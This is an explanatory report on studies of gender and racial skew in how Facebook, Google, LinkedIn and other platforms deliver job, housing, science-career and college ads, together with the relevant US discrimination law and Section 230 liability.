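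Intent does not matter under this rule. In 1983 a federal appeals court found that an employer had violated it with ads placed only to get the best response, based on which sex seemed more likely to be interested. An ad system does something close to this when it favours the people most likely to click.

Title VII covers only employers, employment agencies, unions and joint labor-management committees. The Barrett Group sells coaching and does not appear to place people in jobs, and Google was probably not acting as an employment agency, so the researchers concluded that neither appeared to have broken the law. They noted that California, New York and Pennsylvania also prohibit helping others to discriminate in employment, which could put Google at legal risk when the advertiser is an employer.

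The Fair Housing Act contains a similar ban on discriminatory ads, and it applies to everyone. A platform sued over a housing ad would probably invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that others create. A service loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008, one federal appeals court held that the classified-ads site Craigslist was protected because nothing in its service encouraged users to post discriminatory housing ads. Another held that Roommates.com was not protected for profiles built from users' answers to required questions about their sex and sexual orientation.

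Datta and colleagues applied this distinction to four possible causes of a gap like the one they had found, as though the ad had been for housing:

| Cause of the gap | Would Section 230 protect Google? |
|---|---|
| The advertiser chose to target men | Probably, because Google only offered an optional tool |
| Google's software selected by gender on its own | No, because Google did the targeting |
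| The advertiser chose keywords linked to gender | It depends on the keywords and how Google used them |
| Rivals outbid the advertiser for women | Probably not, because Google decides who sees each ad |

The argument assumes that the choice of audience can help make an ad unlawful. The newspaper columns support this, since the wording of those ads could be neutral and their placement was the violation. A platform could reply that deciding who sees an ad is ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects. That reply is strongest when competing advertisers' bids cause the gap, because an auction that applies the same rules to every bid looks much like a neutral tool. American courts have since considered such arguments in cases about Facebook's ads.

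Even if platforms are immune, the law forbids employers to signal a preference for men or women, but employers cannot fully control who in their target audience will see an ad.

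## A science-careers ad that reached more men than women

Nobody outside Google could tell whether the executive-job ads reached fewer women because rival advertisers had bid more to reach them. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) examined that possibility in *Algorithmic Bias?* by running their own ad for science careers on Facebook in 191 countries. They targeted both sexes, but Facebook showed the ad to men 28 percent more often than to women. They concluded that women cost more to reach because other advertisers bid more for their attention. Their evidence suggests that the higher price was probably part of the cause, but there may have been others.

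### The ad and its audience

The ad was for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It carried the words "Information about STEM careers" and a picture representing those fields. The website ran the same ad in a separate campaign for each country, open to men and women aged 18 and over. It bid at most 20 cents a click and paused each campaign at the end of the day its audience passed 5,000 people. In 29 mostly wealthy countries, the ad had not reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its bid to at most 60 cents.

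To check whether the ad put women off, Lambrecht and Tucker asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.05 for men and 2.11 for women, a negligible difference.

Facebook reported results by country, gender and age group. Across all the countries, they came to:

| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Women's shortfall | Clicks per 1,000 showings, men | Clicks per 1,000 showings, women |
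|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 13% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 25% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 31% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 27% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 16% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54, when information about careers is probably most useful.

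The gap in reach was larger still, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did. In each country and age group, the ad reached about 228 fewer women than men, and the average group had about 616 viewers, which implies that over 40 percent more men than women saw the ad at least once. Lambrecht and Tucker (2021) reported in *Algorithm-Based Advertising* that women aged 25 to 34 were 40 percent less likely to see the ad than men of the same age. That figure is much closer to the gap in reach than to the 25 percent gap in showings.

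### Explanations that Lambrecht and Tucker rejected

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men in every age group. Lambrecht and Tucker take this to rule out the explanation that Facebook showed the ad to fewer women because women were less likely to click. It does rule out the simplest version, in which Facebook correctly predicted that women were less interested. However, they could see only how often women clicked, not Facebook's predictions, which may have been too low. Facebook may also have shown the ad only to the women it considered most likely to respond, who could then click more than men even if women in general were no more interested.

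Another possibility was that women used Facebook less, which gave it fewer chances to show them the ad. In the United States, though, women made up 54 percent of users and liked about twice as many posts as men. Facebook also counted 33 million American women interested in science or engineering, against 26 million men. The worldwide figures are less clear, because women were 59 percent of active users but held only 44 percent of profiles. Women received 44 percent of the ad's showings, which is well below their share of active users but about equal to their share of profiles. They made up about 41 percent of the people the ad reached, which is far below their share of active users and slightly below their share of profiles. Lambrecht and Tucker did not compare the ad's audience with Facebook's users country by country, which would have given a firmer estimate of the skew.

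The researchers tested whether the software had learned local attitudes to women at work. They used World Bank data to compare countries with high and low levels of female employment, girls' primary and secondary schooling, and equality in law and institutions. None of these factors made a significant difference to the gap in reach, and neither did national wealth. The gap in showings, however, was larger where more women worked, the opposite of what local prejudice would produce, and smaller where more girls attended secondary school.

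This test was fairly weak. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker counted every country with missing data as below the median. A comparison between countries also can't detect a stereotype that the software learned from users worldwide and applied everywhere.

### The price of women's attention

Prices could explain why the ad reached more men, even though the website paid an average of 12.086 cents for a man's click and 12.087 cents for a woman's. An advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. If the website bid the same for everyone and ads cost more to show to women, it would lose many auctions for women, and those would not appear in the average.

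Each click cost the same for both sexes, but women clicked more often, so showing them the ad cost more. At 12 cents a click, the website paid about 21 cents for 1,000 showings to women and 17 cents for 1,000 showings to men.

For better evidence, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each gender and age group in each country. The recommended bid averaged 45 cents a click, more than twice the website's opening bid, and was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was only about 2 cents at ages 18 to 24, but 13 cents at 25 to 34 and 10 cents at 35 to 44. This fits the small gap in showings among the youngest adults and the larger gaps among those aged 25 to 44. It fits less well at 45 to 54, where the recommended bid was only 3 cents higher for women but they received 27 percent fewer showings. The recommendations are also an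 indirect measure, since Facebook did not disclose how it calculated them or what rivals bid.

Ads may cost more to show to women because women do more of the buying. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also obtained data from a retailer of household and fashion goods that had run identical campaigns for men and women. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their carts. A retailer with such customers has good reason to bid more to reach women, though the data came from only one company.

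*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an example of how such bidding affects a neutral ad. Two advertisers each have $30 and bid $1 per showing. One wants to reach only women, and the other, the neutral advertiser, wants to reach anyone. Men and women visit the site in turn, and ties are broken at random. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the neutral advertiser has typically spent its $30 reaching all 20 men but only 10 of the women. If its rival had bid $1.10, the rival would have won every woman until its own money ran out, and the neutral ad would have gone almost entirely to men.

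Software that looks for the cheapest showings has the same effect, because a fixed budget buys more showings to men if men cost less.

### Google, Instagram and Twitter

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms, all of which showed the ads more often to men than to women. The costs per 1,000 showings below are calculated from the prices and click rates, or from the total spending, that the researchers report.

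| Platform | Showings to women | Showings to men | Cost per 1,000 showings to women | Cost per 1,000 showings to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | $3.42 | $1.84 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | $4.70 | $5.61 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | $0.59 | $0.71 |

The ad's results on Google fit the price explanation, since showing it to women cost nearly twice as much as showing it to men. But Google required some targeting, and Lambrecht and Tucker chose keywords such as "engineering careers", so the eligible audience may already have been mostly male.

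The other two platforms offer less support for this explanation. On Twitter, showing the ad to a woman cost less than showing it to a man. Lambrecht and Tucker describe women as far more expensive on Instagram because a woman's click cost $1.74 and a man's 95 cents. But that comparison rests on about four clicks by women, and each showing to a woman cost less than one to a man. These figures do not refute the explanation, because they again leave out expensive auctions that the ad lost. They show that the gap appeared on several platforms, but not that it had the same cause on each.

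A French experiment is harder to explain by price. In March 2017, Cecere, Jean and colleagues advertised a computer science school on a social network to pupils aged 16 to 19 at 101 high schools (*STEM and teens*, 2018). The ad appeared an average of 213 times per group to girls and 241 times to boys, although 1,000 showings cost almost the same, at €0.395 for girls and €0.389 for boys. It reached nearly equal numbers of girls and boys but appeared to the boys more often. Cecere and colleagues attribute the gap to stereotyping by the platform's software. Their price data cover only auctions the ad won, so stronger competition for girls remains possible. But Lambrecht and Tucker found no significant price premium for girls under 18, which makes competition a less likely explanation for the younger pupils.

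Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rivals' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They tested a single ad, Facebook gave them group totals, not individual records, and they could not see the auctions. They also had no simultaneous second ad to show whether the ad's subject affected the results. Ali and colleagues later ran different job ads with the same audience and budget, and the results differed in ways that competition alone could not explain.

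### Separate campaigns for men and women

An advertiser who wanted equal reach could run one campaign for men and another for women, and pay more for the second. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the same ad, Facebook automatically rejected it, citing federal employment law and its own policy against excluding either sex from seeing a job ad. The original campaign did not violate Facebook's rules, even though it reached far more men than women.

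Tucker told *Scientific American*, in *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that antidiscrimination law was the main obstacle to an easy solution. Facebook's interpretation of the law was also part of the obstacle. According to Lambrecht and Tucker, the law had not settled whether a company may use targeting to show job ads to more people in a protected group. Still, Facebook had a good reason for a strict rule, because the targeting that can balance an ad's audience can also hide vacancies from women. Facebook can't be sure that an employer running a men-only campaign will also run a matching one for women.

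Separate campaigns for men and women would be an imperfect remedy even if platforms allowed them. The advertiser would reach fewer people for the same money and would have to keep adjusting two budgets as prices changed. Two campaigns could also miss people whose gender the platform does not know. These people received 13 percent of the showings in the Google test, and Corpus and Koenecke had to plan for such users when they split a state agency's budget by gender.

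Tucker said that a larger budget for a single campaign would bring the ad to more women without changing their share of the audience. A higher bid can win more of the auctions to show ads to women, but the gap generally persisted in the 29 countries where the website had raised its bid. There were too few of these countries to study the pattern by age.

Cecere and colleagues tried changing the ad's wording, which avoids the ban on targeting by gender. At about half of the schools, the ad gave the average starting salary "for women" instead of the average starting salary. The new wording did not significantly narrow the gap between girls and boys, and the ad appeared less often to both. A 2024 version of the research included a second test. Its abstract, published by RITM, an economics research centre at Université Paris-Saclay, reports that gender-oriented messages did tend to reduce the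 bias, but again led to fewer showings overall.

Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms let advertisers choose to distribute an ad equally across groups. An employer could then ask for balance without excluding anyone, but someone would still have to pay the higher price of reaching women.

### Whether "apparent" discrimination is the right term

Lambrecht and Tucker call the result "apparent" discrimination because they found no sign that anyone had meant to keep the ad from women. The website asked for the ad to be shown to both sexes, and the other advertisers were looking for customers. They warn regulators not to infer intent from an unequal outcome. They also doubt that publishing the code would have helped, since readers would probably have seen only a system designed to keep advertisers' costs down. Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice president of ads, told Scientific American that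 a campaign may reach more men or more women because of how people respond and how much other advertisers want the same audience.

"Unintended" would be a better word than "apparent", which is fair as a description of motive but can also suggest that the discrimination was an illusion, when women really did see the ad less. Disparate impact does not require intent, and some of the decisions behind the gap were not neutral. Retailers could legally target women, and their choices raised the price for an advertiser who wanted to reach everyone. Facebook had chosen to make career information compete with shopping ads in the same auction.

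The economist Gary Becker argued that competition would tend to reduce discrimination, because an employer willing to hire people whom others reject can hire them for less. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the incentive is reversed here. Women cost more to reach, so an advertiser who insists on equal treatment pays more, and its rivals have no competitive reason to do the same.

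## Facebook ads with the same audience and different content, 2019

Lambrecht and Tucker had no second ad to compare with their science-careers ad, so they could not tell how much of the skew in its audience came from rival advertisers' bids and how much from Facebook's predictions. In 2019, Ali and colleagues, a team from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the advocacy group Upturn, made that comparison by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and varying one feature at a time. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent men. Their ads for supermarket cashier jobs, which targeted the same people at the same time with the same budget, reached an audience that was 85 percent women. The study is strong early evidence that a platform's predictions about an ad can skew who sees it.

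### How paired ads work

Paired ads compete against the same advertisers for the same people. Suppose women cost more to reach, so that a neutral ad ends up with an audience that is 60 percent men. Two job ads should then both reach about 60 percent men. If one reaches 90 percent and the other 15 percent, the higher price of reaching women cannot explain the difference, because it applied to both ads, so the cause must be something about the ads themselves. Imana and colleagues credit Ali's team with developing this method and based their own audit of Meta on it.

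To control who was eligible to see the ads, the researchers generated 20 lists, each of a million random North American phone numbers, and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users to each list. No number appeared on two lists, so ads aimed at different lists did not bid against each other. The researchers repeated some tests with all adult users in the United States and found similar skew. Most ads had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours.

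Ali and colleagues estimated the race of an ad's audience from the viewers' region, using lists drawn from North Carolina's voter records. One list combined 400,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham with 400,000 Black voters from four other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. For example, if Facebook reported 600 viewers in Raleigh–Durham and 400 in Charlotte, they estimated that the audience was 60 percent white.

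A second list swapped the regions. If the ad were simply more popular in one region, its audience might look 60 percent white with one list and 40 percent white with the other, which averages to an even split.

Region is still a rough proxy for race. A Black voter from Charlotte who sees the ad while visiting Raleigh counts as white. Such mislabelling tends to shrink the measured gap. It also affects paired ads about equally, so it is unlikely to cause a difference between them. A more serious weakness is that the researchers targeted their music and job ads at a single larger audience of about 1.8 million voters, with no swapped version.

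### Budget

The team first tested the price explanation that Lambrecht and Tucker had proposed. They ran the same ad several times at each of six daily budgets, $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience was over 55 percent men at very low budgets and under 45 percent men at high ones. The share of women rose with the budget both for the phone-number lists and for all US users.

This would be expected if women cost more to reach, since a small budget goes to the showings that offer the best value. Price may not have been the only factor, because value also depends on how likely Facebook thinks each user is to click, and a larger budget extends the ad to users whom Facebook ranks lower. Whatever the causes, an employer with a small budget could reach a more male audience than a competitor with a larger budget advertising the same job.

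### Bodybuilding and cosmetics

Next, the researchers kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the product advertised. The people who saw the bodybuilding ads were over 75 percent men on average, and over 80 percent men in some cases. The people who saw the cosmetics ads were over 90 percent women.

To find out which part of an ad affected the gender of its audience, the researchers reduced a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad to a link and a blank picture, then restored the other parts. With only the link and blank picture, men made up 48 percent of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40 percent for the cosmetics ad. Adding the headline and text made little difference. With the original pictures, the figures were 91 percent and 5 percent.

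The text had some effect even when the ad included a picture. An ad with the bodybuilding picture and the cosmetics text reached men and women almost equally, while one with the cosmetics picture and the bodybuilding text still went mostly to women.

Two observations suggested that the skew didn't come from Facebook learning from the first viewers that men were clicking on one ad and women on the other. The skew was there from the start of each run, before many people could have responded. When the researchers swapped the pictures on the two ads six and a half hours into one run, the gender balance reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked. Facebook might still have been reacting to early clicks that outsiders had too little data to detect.

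### Pictures that only software could see

To settle the question, Ali and colleagues used pictures that people could not see. An image file can store a transparency level for each pixel. The researchers took five pictures of stereotypical interest to men and five of stereotypical interest to women, including a military scene and a rose, and made copies that were 98 percent transparent. Each file still held the whole picture, but on Facebook the copies looked like white squares. The researchers confirmed this by showing the ads to themselves first.

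The researchers ran the ten original pictures, ten nearly invisible copies and five blank squares at the same time, with the same headline, text, link and budget. When they targeted the phone-number lists, the audience was about 43 percent men for the masculine pictures and 39 percent for the feminine ones, with the blank squares in between. When they opened the ads to all US users, the shares were 58 and 44 percent. The invisible copies reached almost the same mix of men and women as the originals, and the difference between the masculine and feminine copies was far too large to be due to chance.

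People saw the same white square under the same headline whether the ad contained a hidden rose or a hidden military scene, so their reactions could not have caused Facebook's system to treat the ads differently. The advertiser, budget, audience and competition were also the same. The ads differed only in image data that software could read but people could not see. Facebook's system must therefore have analysed the images automatically and used the result to choose who saw each ad.

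The test does not show how that analysis works, and it does not rule out human behaviour as part of the explanation. Software that associates a military scene with men probably learned to do so from how people responded to earlier ads, so past clicks could affect who is shown an ad that nobody has seen yet. The effect was also much smaller than the one for bodybuilding and cosmetics, but the two tests used different pictures and campaign goals, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

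### Music, jobs and housing

The remaining experiments used more realistic ads. Three ads linked to lists of the previous year's best albums. The audience was an estimated 45 percent white for the general list, 80 percent for country music and 13 percent for hip-hop.

The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, from lawyer and nurse to lumberjack and taxi driver, with links to real listings. Each job had five versions of the ad, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no one. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours, targeting the same audience with the same bidding strategy. The lumber ads reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent men. The janitor ads reached an audience that was over 65 percent women and over 75 percent Black, and the taxi ads reached one that was 75 percent Black. The researchers compared every pair of jobs, and most of the differences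 remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

The gender results are more reliable than the racial ones because Facebook reported gender directly and the job ads were not also shown to an audience with the regions swapped. Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, where all the targeted voters were white, made up 72 percent of the lumber ads' audience. If people there were more interested in lumber work than people in Charlotte, some of the apparent racial skew would be due to region.

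The housing experiment did use the swap. Four ads offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or to buy, and a fifth was a generic ad that linked to Google. The estimated audience was 49 percent white for cheap homes to buy and 27 percent white for luxury rentals. The uploaded list was half white and half Black, but the generic ad reached an audience similar to that of the luxury rentals. The Black voters on the list may have been more likely to have Facebook accounts, or may have used Facebook more. The evidence of skew is therefore the gap of 22 percentage points between the two housing ads. The distance of either figure from 50 percent is weak evidence by itself. The ads showed little skew by gender.

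The Intercept reported that some housing ads had reached audiences over 85 percent white and others over 65 percent Black. Those figures came from the first version of the paper, in which some of the ads pictured a white or a Black family. The final experiment left the families out, and the audiences' racial makeup varied much less.

### The person in the picture

The 2019 job ads pictured people of different races and genders, but the results were inconclusive on whether that affected who saw them. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), including two researchers from the earlier study, tested this directly in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*.

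The researchers bought 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of race (Black or white), gender and five age groups from child to elderly. They put each photograph in the same ad for a career guide and ran all the ads at the same time. To measure race more accurately, they used voters from two states that do not border each other, Florida and North Carolina, and ran every ad on both an original and a swapped audience. Less than 1 percent of the showings were outside the two states, compared with about 10 percent outside the chosen regions in 2019.

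Ads that pictured Black people reached audiences that were 74 percent Black on average, compared with 56 percent for ads that pictured white people. Photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and expression, which might affect delivery. To control for these differences, Kaplan and colleagues created faces with an image generator, then altered the apparent race, gender or age while keeping the rest of the picture nearly constant. Making a face look female still tended to broaden its smile, but the results for race were close to those for the photographs.

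| Test | Pictures | Increase in the Black share of the audience when the person pictured was Black |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, users of all ages | 100 | 18.1 points |
| Photographs, users under 45 | 100 | 25.3 points |
| Generated faces, users under 45 | 100 | 23.4 points |
| Job ads with generated faces | 44 | 10.5 points |
| Photographs, audiences matched for local poverty | 24 | 8.5 points |

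The tests ran at different times, so small differences between the rows mean little. The last row comes from a test of whether Facebook was responding to income, which differs by race in the United States. Kaplan and colleagues matched the Black and white voters by the poverty rate of their zip codes, and the effect of race persisted. But Facebook rejected many of the ads, and the 24 remaining pictures were too few to show how much of the original effect poverty might explain.

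The age and gender of the people pictured had more complicated effects. Facebook showed ads with pictures of children mostly to women (59 percent), and ads with pictures of older people to older users. It showed ads with pictures of teenage girls and young women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. Kaplan and colleagues cite press reports of the same pattern with a real advertiser, Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. Its ads featured young women, and Facebook showed them disproportionately to middle-aged men.

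For the job ads, the researchers placed generated faces of adults over backgrounds for the same eleven jobs Ali's team used. A lumber-work ad picturing a Black man reached an audience that was 55 percent Black, compared with 28 percent for the same ad with a white man. The gender of the face had no significant effect. The job still had a large effect, and the janitor ads again went disproportionately to Black women. Because this experiment swapped the regions, it makes a regional explanation of the racial skew in 2019 much less likely.

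An employer that is barred from targeting ads by race can therefore still influence the racial make-up of an ad's audience through its choice of picture. This could help a company that wants more Black applicants, but a company that routinely uses pictures of white men will reach fewer Black people, probably without knowing it. Kaplan and colleagues did not repeat the invisible-image test, so some of the effect could come from how the first viewers responded to the faces.

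### Test ads and real employers

Both teams ran their own ads, and Ali and colleagues warn that their lumber ads do not show how Facebook delivers every lumber ad. A real employer may spend more over several weeks, and in the budget test larger budgets reached more women. A longer campaign also gives Facebook more clicks to learn from, which could correct a mistaken prediction or reinforce it. The exact percentages for each job therefore don't reliably predict who would see an ad for a particular vacancy.

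It is less plausible that the skew exists only in tests, because the ads led to real job listings and ordinary users saw them. Corpus and Koenecke also found skew in a real campaign on Google. A state agency was advertising advice and grants for people starting businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. In data from April to November 2024, the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male.

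### The defence that skew is relevance

Facebook said at the time that "we try to show people the ads that are most pertinent to them". Advertisers generally want this, because they are paying for clicks or sales, and Facebook told them that ads with higher relevance scores would cost less to deliver. On this view, a skewed audience is a sign that the system works. Ali and colleagues accept that the music ads could be an example, since country music and hip-hop do have different audiences. Corpus and Koenecke call skew an expected feature of online advertising. Correcting it can also reduce an advertiser's clicks.

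Delivery can exaggerate a difference in interest, which weakens the defence. Suppose 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women would click on an ad for lumber work. If equal numbers of men and women saw it, women would account for 40 percent of the clicks. But when predicted clicks decide the auctions, women could end up with only 10 percent of the showings. Most of the women who wanted the job would then never learn of it.

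Facebook's delivery of the ads with invisible pictures is harder to defend. People saw only a white square, which is no more relevant to men than to women, so choosing viewers by the hidden picture helped neither the users nor the advertiser. The test was artificial, but it shows that delivery follows the software's prediction even when the prediction has no connection with what people see. Predictions can also produce the clicks that seem to confirm them. The Intercept argued that women may click on secretarial ads because those are the job ads Facebook shows them.

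Advertisers have long placed ads where they expected to find interested customers. Ali and colleagues point out that newspaper and television advertisers can also choose to pay for a broad audience and be confident of reaching it, which Facebook does not guarantee. Facebook's users can remove some of the interests the company has inferred, but they cannot correct it if it concludes that they would not want a certain job.

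Ali and colleagues do not treat all skew as wrong, and their legal concerns are about ads for things such as jobs and housing. Relevance would be a better defence of skewed delivery of job ads if men and women differed in their qualifications for the job, but the 2019 study did not test this. The Intercept (2021) reported that a later audit tested this and found gender skew that qualifications could not justify.

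### Facebook's response

Days before the study appeared, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination, in part over how it delivered ads. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's AI systems discriminated against people (quoted in Stoyanovich and Wood, *Responsible Data Science*). The study was the first from outside the company to provide such evidence, although it did not show that Facebook had broken the law.

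Facebook did not dispute the findings when The Intercept asked about them. A spokesperson said that the company opposed discrimination in any form, that its important changes to its targeting tools were "only a first step", and that it was examining ad delivery with academics and civil rights experts. Facebook also asked Ali and colleagues to label their racial figures as estimates, which they did.

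Facebook's *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019) lists changes that stopped advertisers in these three fields from choosing an audience by age, gender or zip code and left them far fewer other categories. The changes made it harder for an employer to exclude women deliberately, but they would not have altered the results above, because Ali's team had not targeted by gender or race. Broader audiences may even increase the platform's influence over who sees an ad, since Facebook then has more people to choose among.

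Ali and colleagues suggested that platforms could turn off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit ads and show those ads to a random sample of the eligible audience. If the ads still competed in the ordinary auction, the skew caused by price would remain. Meta instead kept its predictions and chose to adjust delivery while an ad is running. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022), it promised to bring the age, gender and estimated race of a housing ad's audience into line with those of the people eligible to see it.

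## Job and college ads that separate bias from qualifications, 2021 to 2025

After the 2019 study, Facebook could still argue, with some force, that its software might show lumber job ads mostly to men because men are more likely than women to have worked in the industry and so to be qualified. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested that defence with pairs of ads for jobs that had the same requirements but were at employers with different gender makeups. Facebook's delivery still differed by gender, while LinkedIn's mostly did not. The researchers later used the same idea to compare the delivery of college ads by race, and a civil rights group is relying on those results in a lawsuit against Meta.

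### The defence based on qualifications

Employers may recruit people with the right skills even if one sex has those skills more often, and Imana and colleagues expected platforms to defend skewed ad delivery on this basis. They pointed to an exception in Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, for a "bona fide occupational qualification", which they describe as a requirement necessary to do the job. The exception is narrower than that, covering only jobs for which sex, religion or national origin is itself a genuine requirement. A platform would have a stronger defense if it argued that its software looked for relevant experience and that this produced the unequal audience. This could defeat a claim of disparate impact, which depends partly on whether the practice is justified.

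Ads for lumberjacks and cashiers cannot separate bias from qualifications, because different people qualify for each job. The researchers therefore chose pairs of jobs that the same people would qualify for, at employers with different proportions of women. If the platform's software had learned from past behaviour that men respond to one company and women to another, it might repeat that pattern even though the jobs were alike.

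| Job | Employer expected to draw men | Employer expected to draw women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops) |

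The evidence on the gender makeup of the employers' staff is uneven. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay-gap report, although the ads were for jobs in North Carolina, and the sales figures describe whole industries. Errors in these figures would do little damage, because if two paired employers actually had similar staff, the software would have no pattern to repeat and the test would probably find nothing. It matters more that the paired jobs have matching requirements. A platform could object that selling cars takes different knowledge from selling rings, but it would have to make a similar objection to all three pairs of jobs.

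### Measuring the gap

The researchers ran the ads in February 2021, with neutral wording and a picture of the company's logo or office. Each ad had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day, and each pair ran on three audiences. Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn does not tell advertisers viewers' gender, but it does report their county, so the researchers inferred gender from county. They used lists of North Carolina voters, as Ali's team had done for race. LinkedIn matched about 12 percent of the names to accounts, or roughly 100,000 people per list.

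To decide whether a gap could be due to chance, they used a Z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of that size:

**Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two ads' audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of those audiences, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. If the platform treats the ads alike, Z will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time.

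In one LinkedIn run, for example, women made up 54.5 percent of the audience for the Instacart ad (232 women and 194 men) and 49.2 percent of the audience for the Domino's ad (233 women and 241 men). The gap is in the expected direction, but Z is only about 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Facebook and LinkedIn compared

On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant gap in the expected direction, with relatively more men seeing the ads for Domino's, Nvidia and the car dealership, and relatively more women seeing those for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweller. The Z-statistic was at least 11 in every run for the sales jobs.

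On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant gap. The other, a run of the sales ads, had a Z of about 2.15, just over the significance threshold. Imana and colleagues say the gap ran opposite to what they expected, but they describe it as more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they had predicted. With nine runs, one result that close to the threshold is weak evidence of a real gap.

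The LinkedIn test was also less sensitive than the Facebook one. With audiences of about 450 people, a gap had to be around 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. LinkedIn also hides counties with two or fewer viewers, so in one set of runs the researchers could not infer the gender of 31 to 44 percent of the audience. They may therefore have missed a small skew in LinkedIn's delivery, but they would probably have detected one as strong as Facebook's.

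The contrast weakens the argument that skew of this size is unavoidable when a platform ranks ads by predicted response, because LinkedIn ranks ads that way too. But LinkedIn's users come to the site with work in mind and list their job titles and education, so its software may have better information about who wants a job and less need to rely on patterns linked to gender.

### The employer's choice of objective

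In the runs above, Imana and colleagues chose the "conversion" objective, which directs ads to people likely to apply for the job or take some other action. Facebook could argue that the employer had asked for likely applicants and that this request caused any skew.

The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook ads with the "reach" objective, which aims to show an ad to as many people in the audience as possible. The gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of the nine runs. These were all three runs for the software jobs and two of three for each of the others. An employer's choice of objective can therefore make the skew worse, but Facebook's software still delivered the two ads differently even with the "reach" objective.

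The researchers cannot tell from either objective whether women were more interested in working for Instacart, because they controlled for job requirements but not for people's preferences. Interest is a weaker legal defence than qualifications, since the 1983 federal appeals court ruling had already held an employer liable for placing ads according to which sex seemed more likely to respond.

### For-profit and public colleges

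*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the design to race. The researchers chose education partly because Meta's efforts to reduce skew covered only housing, employment and credit. For-profit colleges in the United States also have a history of recruiting heavily among racial minorities, and their students tend to leave with more debt and lower earnings than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones.

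The researchers looked for colleges that admitted most applicants and offered part-time online degrees, so that neither grades nor distance would explain who saw the ads. Each college also needed at least 5,000 students and had to be advertising on Meta already, so that Meta's software would have data to learn from. Three for-profit colleges met these conditions, and the researchers paired each with a public one.

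| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. As in the 2019 study, the researchers inferred race from region and repeated every test with the regions swapped, so the three pairs took six runs. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $50 and reached at least 1,500 people.

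The researchers then compared the Black share of the two audiences in each pair. They used a one-sided Z-test, which tests only for the gap they had predicted, a larger Black share for the for-profit college. This lowers the significance threshold from 1.96 to 1.64. Adjusting for the number of tests did not change which results were significant.

They ran three versions of the experiment. The first used neutral ads with the same headline and a picture of the campus or logo. The second used ads that the colleges had run themselves. The third replaced the for-profit colleges with DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, and again used the universities' own ads. The exact shares below come from the Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the lawsuit and gives one example from each version.

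| Ads | Significant runs | Example: Black share, for-profit or scrutinised college | Example: Black share, public college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 of 6 | 54.0% | 46.6% |
| Colleges' own | 6 of 6 | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| Colleges with legal scrutiny | 4 of 6 | 52.6% | 44.3% |

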